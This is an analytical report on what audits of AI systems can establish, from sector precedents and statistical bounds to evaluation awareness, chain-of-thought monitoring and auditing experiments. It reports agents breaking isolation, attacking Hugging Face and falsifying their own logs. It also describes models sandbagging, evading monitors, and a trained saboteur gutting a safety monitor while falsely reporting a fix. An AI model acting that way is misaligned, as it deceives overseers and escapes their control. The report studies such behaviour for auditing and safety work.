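The commentary also describes a way of finding the reasons from a scoring system, which works well for a points table. The earlier applicant with 200 points gained 20 for her years in the job and lost 60 for a missed payment and 60 for her debts. Suppose that applicants who only just pass gain an average of 28 points for employment, lose 24 for missed payments and lose 50 for debts, for a total of 254. She falls short by 8 points on employment, 36 on missed payments and 10 on debts. The missed payment is the main reason, and anyone with a copy of the table can confirm it.

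In a neural network, which has no such column of points, the effect of a missed payment may depend on the applicant's income and the age of the account. The lender therefore needs a post-hoc method to divide the score among the inputs. Two reasonable methods can disagree about which input contributed most, so the lender has to choose one and be able to defend its result as accurate. A justification, as the ISO/IEC draft defines it, would not be enough, because it need not name what affected the decision.

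This is the strictest explanation requirement in the three sectors. It applies to every refusal, with no exception for complicated models. A lender that cannot give accurate reasons has to change its method or its model. As with Article 86, though, careful tests on the inputs may be enough, and nobody has to understand the network as a whole.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, points out weaknesses in current post-hoc explanation techniques. It suggests that supervisors could accept less explainability in return for better performance, as long as banks manage the risks properly. That trade is reasonable for a model that forecasts the bank's own losses, because the bank bears much of the loss from an error and benefits from the accuracy. The same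 reasoning doesn't apply to the refused borrower. Greater accuracy across 10,000 applicants gives her nothing she can check unless the lender can also say what counted against her.

### What the sectors have in common

| Rule | Status in 2026 | Who should be able to understand what | What can stand in for a full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper and 2025 proposal | Guidance in use; binding rules still in preparation | Engineers and investigators: why the system behaved as it did. Crew: what they need to act in time | Learning assurance and safety risk mitigation |
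| FDA's guidance on AI devices | Draft; the guidance on change control is final | Users: what the output means and where the device is weak | Clinical performance evidence, labelling and tests with users |
| Exemption for clinical decision support | Statute in force; guidance revised in January 2026 | Health professionals: the basis of a recommendation | Nothing within the exemption; the company can seek authorisation as a device |
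| US model-risk guidance | Revised in April 2026; not enforceable | The bank: the model's design, limits and reliability | Benchmarking, outcomes analysis and monitoring |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Statute in force | Refused applicants: the specific reasons | Nothing |

The last column suggests that regulators accept substitutes for explanation where its purpose is safety or accuracy, because other evidence can serve that purpose. A doctor mostly wants the diagnosis to be right, and a trial can show how often it is. A borrower wants to correct a mistake in her file, improve her chances next time or contest unfair treatment, and the lender's accuracy figures don't help her do any of these. A scheme owner who wants to make explanation mandatory has the best precedent in cases where a person is owed reasons for a decision.

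Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internals, has so far contributed little to such approvals. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) argues that its findings are underused in medical AI and autonomous systems because the people who would rely on them cannot certify that they are valid. The FDA has the same concern about explanation tools.

### Why the comparison fails for general-purpose models

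In all three sectors, the evidence for a model covers a specific use. EASA has applicants define the conditions under which the system is meant to work, called its operational domain. The FDA assesses a device for an intended use in an intended population. The banking agencies warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. By contrast, the developer of a general-purpose model sells one system to people who use it to write software, draft contracts and ask about their symptoms, and learns of many uses only after release.

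Much of the substitute evidence is weaker when a model has no fixed use. The cancer detector's manufacturer can draw a sample of patients, look up their biopsy results and set a pass mark of 85%. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people will ask a chatbot over the next year, and many of its answers cannot be checked against anything like a biopsy result. Outcomes analysis is also harder. A bank sees thousands of defaults each year and can adjust its model, but a developer that claims its model will not help with a catastrophic attack has no outcomes to check that claim against unless such an attack happens.

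Regulators have been cautious about this extension. The US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the revised guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", although its principles apply to other AI models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers now have to resolve many of the questions about AI themselves. EASA's concept paper covers machine learning, including deep learning, but leaves the other techniques in EASA's roadmap to later issues. These include hybrid techniques, among which the roadmap places large language models. Neither the guidance nor the concept paper is a precedent for approving a general-purpose model on performance alone.

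One answer is to approve each application instead. A company could use a general-purpose model to build a tool that only summarises discharge letters for hospital doctors, and test it for that use like any other device. The tool would have a fixed use, but the company may know little about the underlying model. In its draft, FDA asks manufacturers to specify the data set used to pre-train any model they build on and how they obtained the model. A company that rents access through an interface may be unable to specify the data set, and the developer could replace the model before the company finishes its tests.

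Approving the summarising tool would also leave the developer's broader claims untested. To certify the model itself, the developer can either list the uses that the certificate covers, which would exclude most of what customers do with the model, or make a claim that holds across all uses, such as that the model has no hidden objective. The three sectors offer good precedents for the first kind of certificate but almost none for the second.

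## What can an audit establish without looking inside the model?

An audit that doesn't examine a model's internals can establish whether a company followed its procedures, what a system did on recorded occasions, and how often it fails at a defined task. It provides much weaker evidence that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. This has become harder to check from outside because recent language models often recognise when they are being tested, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's flagship model has become a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

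### Documents, interviews and logs

Documents and interviews mainly support claims about what people did. Suppose the lender says a separate team validates every version of its credit network before release. The auditor can read the validation reports, compare their dates with the release dates and interview two validators separately. If everything matches, she has good grounds to believe the validation took place. An interview may also reveal something nobody wrote down, for example that the team skipped self-employed applicants to meet a deadline.

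The same reports are weaker evidence about the network. If a report gives a gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points, the auditor knows only that somebody reported that figure. To check it, she has to repeat the calculation on data she trusts.

Logs support claims about particular events, such as "Version 14 refused this applicant on 3 March with a score of 9.1%". They are good evidence only if they are complete and nobody has altered them. The auditor can check completeness by picking 200 refusal letters at random from the lender's post room and looking up each refusal in the log. She can check for alterations by rerunning some of the logged decisions. But a log covers only past decisions, so she can't use it to establish how the network would score a new kind of applicant.

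### How many clean tests are enough

Behavioural tests support claims about how often a system fails. If an auditor sees no failures in $n$ test cases, she can work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but she can't conclude that it is zero.

Call the true failure rate $p$. The probability of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, the auditor rules out any rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

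$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The result is called the 95% upper bound.

| Clean trials | Claim they support | Failures still possible in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | Below 1% | Up to 100,000 |
| About 3,000 | Below 0.1% | Up to 10,000 |
| About 3 million | Below one in a million | Up to 10 |

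The 95% describes the reliability of the method. About one in twenty systems that fail exactly 1% of the time would pass all 299 trials. If one trial fails, the auditor needs 473 trials in total to support "below 1%". The formula also applies to the refusal letters. If all 200 are in the log, she can say with the same confidence that fewer than 1.5% of refusals are missing from it.

Claims about rare failures quickly become impractical to test when a person has to judge each result. If an expert needs ten minutes to decide whether a chatbot's medical answer is dangerous, judging three million answers would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work.

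The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- The cases come from real use. If the lender supplies 299 applications from people with permanent jobs, the result doesn't apply to the self-employed.
- The trials are independent. Rewording 10 questions 30 times each produces 300 prompts but much less information than 300 separate questions would.
- The system stays the same. If the lender retrains its network in May, a bound from April applies to the old version. For a chatbot, new instructions or access to new tools may matter as much as retraining.
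- The auditor recognises a failure when she sees one. If her checks miss half of all failures, 299 clean trials support only "below 2%".
- The system behaves the same way in a test as in use.

The last assumption is safe for the credit network, which receives the same few hundred numbers whether an applicant or an auditor submits them, but much less safe for a large language model.

### Statistical testing as the basis of certification

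Some researchers think such tests should be the core of certification. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticised the draft EU AI Act for requiring a huge amount of documentation without setting any testable level of quality. Nessler and Hochreiter are machine-learning researchers, and Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, a company that sells certification, so he has a professional interest in the proposal.

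Their argument starts from how developers make these models. Engineers can reason about what the ordinary software they write will do, but a deep network comes from an optimisation process that nobody can predict, and small changes in the settings can produce a very different model. A model may work on three or four inputs and fail on a similar one. They conclude that the only way to know how well it works is to measure it, as researchers measure the effect of a drug in a randomised trial.

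Nessler and colleagues require three things:

1. A definition of the application precise enough for random sampling. It has to explain in words how someone could gather one case at a time, clearly enough for independent experts to understand it in the same way. For a medical model, that could include the type of X-ray machine and how staff position the patient.
2. Minimum performance levels, which come from a risk analysis. The developer decides how often each harmful error may occur and builds the model to meet that target.
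3. A test against those levels on fresh random cases. No information about the cases may reach the training process, even through what the engineers know.

The third requirement rules out a fixed official test set. Once a certificate depends on a known set of cases, nobody can be sure that information about them hasn't leaked into training. The requirement also makes "representative" test data, a term regulators favor, nearly meaningless unless the data is a random sample drawn after training ended.

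For the lender, the definition might be "an application from a resident adult, received online or in a branch after the training data ended". The certifier could then draw a few thousand applications and measure the gap in approval rates. Accuracy is harder to measure, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, the lender would have to approve a random sample of them and wait to see who repays. This costs money but would produce better evidence than documentation.

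This scheme doesn't require interpretability. In it, logging, human oversight and other inspection methods are important but secondary to the test. The case for the scheme is strong when a system has a defined use, and it exposes a real weakness in management-system standards, which set no performance level. However, the case depends entirely on the first requirement, which a general-purpose model can't meet as a whole, so a certifier would have to divide the model's work into uses narrow enough to sample.

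### What records established about the Hugging Face incident

Auditors can also reconstruct an incident from the records it left. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to its premises to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in six days there. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

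The investigators had no access to the main model involved, not even to ask it questions. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. These records were enough to establish that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

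The investigators also checked how complete their records were. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had gaps, though, so the investigators had a little over 90% of the activity.

The agents had also interfered with the evidence, deliberately falsifying actions in at least 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments but couldn't rule out subtler ones. An auditor who relies on logs should therefore ask whether the system under audit could have changed them, which an auditor of the lender's credit network would hardly need to consider.

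The investigators took OpenAI's word for some statements, such as its attestation that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign that this was false. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls when it drafted the report.

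The investigators were much less certain about why the agents joined the attack. They had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 participants, allowing several for each. The AI agents labeled 97 participants as interested in the program that would score their test, and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. In a further attempt to pick one main motive for each participant, about 60% fell into the first group and 30% into the second. The investigators had no time to inspect these labels carefully, and said the two motives were often hard to tell apart. In their report, they said only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning about the scoring program.

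The method is another reason for doubt, because the investigators had so much text to read that they had to delegate most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no case of it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed one.

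The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. Such an inquiry might take weeks or months. The investigators also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and a record of one week in July is not enough to determine that.

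### Why a clean test says little about a hidden objective

Suppose that before testing a language model, an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden objective. She gives it a test that every ordinary model passes. A model with a hidden objective usually behaves well during the test too, and passes 90% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it has a hidden objective:

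$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 1} = \frac{0.045}{0.995} \approx 4.5\%.$$

The pass lowers the probability of a hidden objective by only half a percentage point, because models with and without one nearly always pass. If a model with a hidden objective passed only 10% of the time, a pass would lower the probability to about 0.5%. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when models with hidden objectives rarely pass.

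A model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, in which case repeating the test adds almost no evidence. Ten passes would lower the probability to about 1.8% only if each were an independent chance to catch the model. For the same reason, even three million clean trials in the table can't bound the rate of a behaviour that the model shows only when it takes the situation to be real.

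A failure is much more informative than a pass. If ordinary models fail the test by accident 1% of the time, a failure would raise the probability of a hidden objective from 5% to about 34%, enough to justify a serious investigation. Behavioural tests can therefore provide good evidence of a problem even when passing them does little to rule one out.

The 90% is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has a collection of models with naturally occurring hidden objectives to measure it on. Researchers can train models to have such objectives and count how many pass, but those models may be easier or harder to catch than one that acquired its objective by accident. A certifier who claimed that a pass lowered the risk to an exact figure would be relying on a guess.

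### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, can help it pass an audit. When evaluators tested whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter a user's political views, the model guessed that it was in a test and asked them to be honest about it, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

Measurements of evaluation awareness vary by model and method. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment evaluation in 14% of samples. Apollo Research could not rule out that the model behaved better in its tests than elsewhere, but it also found no clear evidence of this. Across all test environments combined, GPT-5 deceived less often when it mentioned being tested, but this pattern came from differences between the environments. Within a single environment,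 awareness and deception had no consistent relationship.

Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, from gentic.news, quotes this statement. Apollo's decision to limit its conclusions is a good example for auditors, who will be under pressure to report a clean result as a pass.

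These figures cover only what the models wrote. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic also analysed Claude Mythos Preview's internal activations, and estimated that the model considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. An auditor with black-box access could not have produced that estimate. The estimate isn't comparable with the 14% for GPT-5, because the models, tests and methods all differ.

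The same summary reports that clear written cases of test awareness appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which someone tells the model that a misaligned AI has stolen it. This makes it harder to correct for awareness by discarding the tests the model recognised. If a model recognised 30% of 3,000 trials at random, the other 2,100 would still support a bound of about 0.14%. But if it mostly recognises the scenarios that would tempt it to do something terrible, discarding them removes the trials the auditor needs most.

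OpenAI acknowledges a related limit in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model it released in September 2026. The card measures "verbalized metagaming", which is reasoning in the chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to emphasise that this metric covers only what the model writes, and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra may notice tests more often than its predecessor but write about it less, since it solves tasks with far fewer words. That is plausible, but the number of words alone can't show what the model left out.

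### What a chain of thought can add

A chain of thought often contains information that the final answer does not, and an auditor can read it without access to weights or activations. For example, a coding agent might write in its reasoning that it will special-case the checks, then deliver a program that passes all of them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could say something about the agents' motives only because they had the agents' reasoning.

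In a July 2025 position paper, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere called this source of evidence new and fragile (TNW, 2026). A model might learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of its text. But in an earlier study of how well models can control their chains of thought, OpenAI found that this control weakened as models reasoned for longer, and judged it unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

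OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

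OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. A model that can hide its reasoning on instruction may never do so on its own. But the system card, as quoted in the essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning also contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour in standard evaluations. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that monitoring chains of thought "has no good substitute now".

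Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a design in which part of the model's reasoning never appears in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused the publication that first reported this of causing undue alarm. Whoever is right, auditors face a practical problem, because a monitor can only read what the model writes.

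OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Some of the difference probably reflects better behaviour, but if the monitor that raised the flags relied partly on chains of thought, less revealing reasoning could also have lowered the count. An auditor would want to know how many of the flags came from actions alone. OpenAI concludes that the field needs methods of auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

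### The audit gap

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu used the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that a law or guideline assumes and the access that independent evaluators can get. They examined 21 instruments, including the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, voluntary codes and a vetoed bill.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that each claim about a model needs evidence suited to it. They accept behavioural tests as evidence for robustness, limits on bias and the presence of a capability. To show the absence of hidden objectives or deception, they ask for evidence from the model's internals. They don't think interpretability is mature enough to supply all of that evidence yet, and they propose a voluntary pilot.

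An audit can easily show that a model has a capability, since one successful attack in a test proves that the model can carry it out. Developers more often want to show that a dangerous capability is absent, and the paper's table of claims has no row for that. Elsewhere, the paper describes behavioural evidence as often adequate for "narrow capability bounds" but not for "bounded catastrophic capability". The line between the two is unclear. If a model fails to design a certain weapon in a test, the auditor has to consider whether it lacks the skill, was prompted badly or deliberately underperformed.

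The paper gives each instrument a colour. Green means that evaluators can routinely check the instrument's claims, amber that they could do so in part or with special arrangements, and red that they would need access nobody currently gives them at scale. The full inventory has three red entries, although the text refers to four. Another sixteen are amber, one is split between green and amber (Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify) and one has no colour. The paper checks only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text and relies on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest.

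The coding of SB 53 is also open to dispute on substance. Under the paper's definition, the gap depends on the access that an instrument's accepted evidence assumes. For SB 53, the paper lists behavioural tests and documents, which outside evaluators can often obtain. It still codes the law red because it takes the law to require claims such as the absence of hidden objectives. But SB 53 mainly requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a company could do so without claiming that its model has no hidden objective. A more literal reading of the law could justify amber or even green. The paper tests how far its overall result depends on five contestable amber entries, but it keeps the assumption that the instruments require claims of absence, so the test doesn't answer this objection.

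Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that part of the gap may be deliberate. Regulators often require good procedures because they know nobody can prove the outcome. Both authors work for an AI company, and such companies have a stake in what evidence regulators accept. Their narrower point about absence claims still holds, because it follows from the same reasoning as the 5% example and doesn't depend on which colour SB 53 deserves.

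An audit can certify the safeguards around a model instead of the model's objectives. In an approach called control, the developer arranges the model's surroundings so that it can do little harm even if it has a hidden objective. A certificate could state, for example, that an agent cannot send data outside the company's network without a person's approval. An auditor can test this without looking inside the model by giving a team the agent's permissions and asking them to get data out. The team would have to make a serious attempt, since OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents isolated before the Hugging Face incident.

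## Do auditors who can look inside a model find more?

Access to a model's internals helps auditors find some hidden behaviours, but experiments don't show a consistent advantage over black-box methods. In the largest comparison, the best black-box tools found more than any interpretability tool. In a UK government experiment, auditors gained most from being allowed to train the models. Training requires deeper access than querying, but auditors can do it without understanding how a model works. Almost all of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted.

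### The argument for deeper access

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor who can only query it has to guess which inputs matter. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such an auditor is likely to miss unusual failures, such as a backdoor that responds only to a hidden trigger. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which has a stake in auditors getting deeper access.

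White-box access makes it much faster to search for inputs that cause failures. Suppose an auditor wants to find 20 words that, added to a forbidden request, make a chatbot comply. If the model's vocabulary is 100,000 words, there are two million ways to change just one of the 20. With only black-box access, she has to try changes and watch the results. White-box access lets her calculate a gradient, which estimates how far each change would push the model towards complying, and then test only the most promising few hundred. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had calculated them on an open model and reused them. An auditor who can't calculate gradients on the model she is testing can therefore still get some of their benefit.

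An auditor with white-box access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, often on only a few examples. Developers try to train dangerous abilities out of their models but sometimes only suppress them, and a little fine-tuning can bring them back. If the auditor restores an ability this way, she knows that anyone who stole the weights could do the same.

Interpretability could, in principle, support a claim that a model lacks a property. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor might suspect that a chatbot gives conservatives and liberals different answers to please them. With queries alone, she can only compare pairs of conversations and report that she found no difference. With white-box access, she can train a probe to tell from the model's activations which kind of user is speaking. If that proved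 impossible, the model would have no basis for treating the two groups differently, and this would be stronger evidence than a sample of conversations. In practice, a large language model's activations probably encode a user's politics once the user has mentioned them, so the probe would succeed and the auditor still wouldn't know whether the model tailors its answers.

Outside-the-box access adds other kinds of evidence. If auditors know that a developer had an unrepresentative group of people produce its training data, they can test for biases that group may have passed on. If they know what the developer has already tested, they can test something else. Researchers who searched through popular training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Access to the developer's code and settings can also save auditors weeks of preparation before they fine-tune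 a model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box methods work on any type of model, provide concrete evidence about the audited system, and avoid some of the risks of stronger access. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test. It does not settle when an audit needs more than black-box access.

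Casper and colleagues survey methods but do not compare auditors with different levels of access. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still consider it unclear whether current interpretability methods suit the critical failures that behavioural methods handle badly. Several groups have run relevant experiments since 2025.

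### A blind search for a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested auditors with a game. One group trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model pursues whatever its training process rewards, even if people don't want it.

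*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as a success for interpretability, because teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed a team that had no access to the training data. But that comparison mixes two kinds of access, so the weaker team may have fallen behind because it lacked the tools, the data or both.

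Access to the training data could matter a great deal in this game. Sheshadri and colleagues credit the game with inspiring a method of planting a behaviour by training the model on invented documents that describe that behaviour. An auditor who can search such documents may find the answer in plain English without looking at any activations. A hidden objective that arose by accident would probably leave no such description in the data.

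To separate the effects of weight access and data access, an experimenter would have to give some teams the weights without the data and others the data without the weights. Each group would need several teams, because with only four in total, a difference in results could also reflect the teams' skill.

### AI agents as auditors

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave an agent the same task as the human teams, with a chat interface, a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It often settled on an early guess and neglected other possibilities. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

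With agents, researchers can also measure whether a particular tool improves the result. Anthropic concludes that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. This is better evidence that interpretability itself helped than the game with human auditors provided. But it comes from a single model, and Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse elsewhere.

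A different Anthropic agent probed a set of test models only through conversations, running hundreds in parallel, and found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted in them. Its targets were different, so 70% and 42% are not comparable. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, AuditBench. They trained 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One is to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Another is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

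Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using a milder and a stricter method. Before this step, models trained on documents admitted it in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations in response to about 9%. After the stricter training, the rates were about 2% and 1%, according to a summary by the researchers.

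An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each of the 56 models and then submitted up to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is generous. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one further tool. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times, for more than 11,000 runs in all. Some of the results were:

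| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model that writes many prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
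| Steering towards honesty by changing the model's activations | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all move the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the agent drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

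White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained from documents with the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained from conversations with the same milder training, and they lowered success by between 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on models with the stricter training. Text completion with a helper did much better even where white-box tools did best, at 86.6%.

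Black-box access in AuditBench includes more than a customer usually gets. Text completion and prefilling don't need weights or activations, but they need control over the exact text that goes into the model, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't offer. An auditor who wanted to use the most successful tools would have to ask the developer for this control.

Results for individual behaviours were mixed. One model was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone mentioned specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, because it could use features about AI governance and regulation to decide what to ask about. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's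 activations, it succeeded in 14. But with two of the black-box tools with a helper, it succeeded in 15.

No white-box tool helped with the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the behaviour was planted, when it had the model generate users' messages. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated such users.

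White-box tools performed poorly partly because the agent used them badly. In a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles. A human expert might have used the clue better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may narrow the gap. The agent also underused black-box tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a plain text-completion tool, it never used it.

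AuditBench doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. An agent that always makes ten guesses would presumably flag every model for something. The missing false-positive rate matters more for certification than for research.

### Auditors against models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include clean models. The UK AI Security Institute led this experiment, in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging.

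Two of the models sandbagged. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on most tests unless a password of rarely used symbols came first. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and its password was an indent of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in the list of available tools.

The other three were benign, but the red team made two of them look odd. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched language in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a small, honest model with inactive layers added to make it look large.

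The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models. It gave these probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | Without training the models | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
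| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, counting 50% as the dividing line. At the end of the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The percentages were extreme partly because, under the rules, the team could win only by giving at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model.

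The team based most of its first answers on prompting. It expected a change of prompt to improve a sandbagging model much more than an honest one, but honest models sometimes improved just as much, even with irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses.

Probes gave the most accurate evidence in the first phase. The team had trained them on activations from models told to play an honest or a dishonest character, and the scores were clearly and consistently raised on Cedar. The probe results on Cedar were correct, but the team had no good way of knowing that. Double negatives also raised the scores, a probe on Oak failed the team's own checks, and it was hard to tell what a normal score was. The team therefore gave the probes little weight and did not change its conclusion because of them.

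The team fine-tuned every model except Yew, for which it had no time, on one correct worked example from a test, expecting that a sandbagger would recover abilities it already had. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tests, which exposed it as a sandbagger. The researchers later found that the training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time before trying this. Baobab, which was benign, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions and stayed under suspicion.

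Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, so this result supports their general argument. It gives much less support to interpretability, because the team trained Cedar and measured its scores without learning anything about its internal workings. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. An auditor who only wants to know how capable a model is could fine-tune it on an example before each test and report the higher score, but she still wouldn't know whether the model had underperformed on purpose.

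The game's rules favoured the probes because the red team could train its models to evade black-box detection methods but not white-box ones. A developer trying to deceive an auditor might fool the probes as well. The sample is also very small. Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the first result doesn't prove that the blue team's methods were worse than guessing.

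Black-box methods worked better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. The team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other through prompting, and accused none of the three benign models. The sandbaggers' mistakes were more obviously deliberate in that game, and the benign models had no distracting habits.

### When transcripts were enough

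An auditor may not need to look inside a model that does not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic. When one had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it emptied the lists of warning signs the monitor looked for and reported that the problem was fixed.

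Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. An automated agent had already produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour. He classified all five models correctly without analysing activations. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time.

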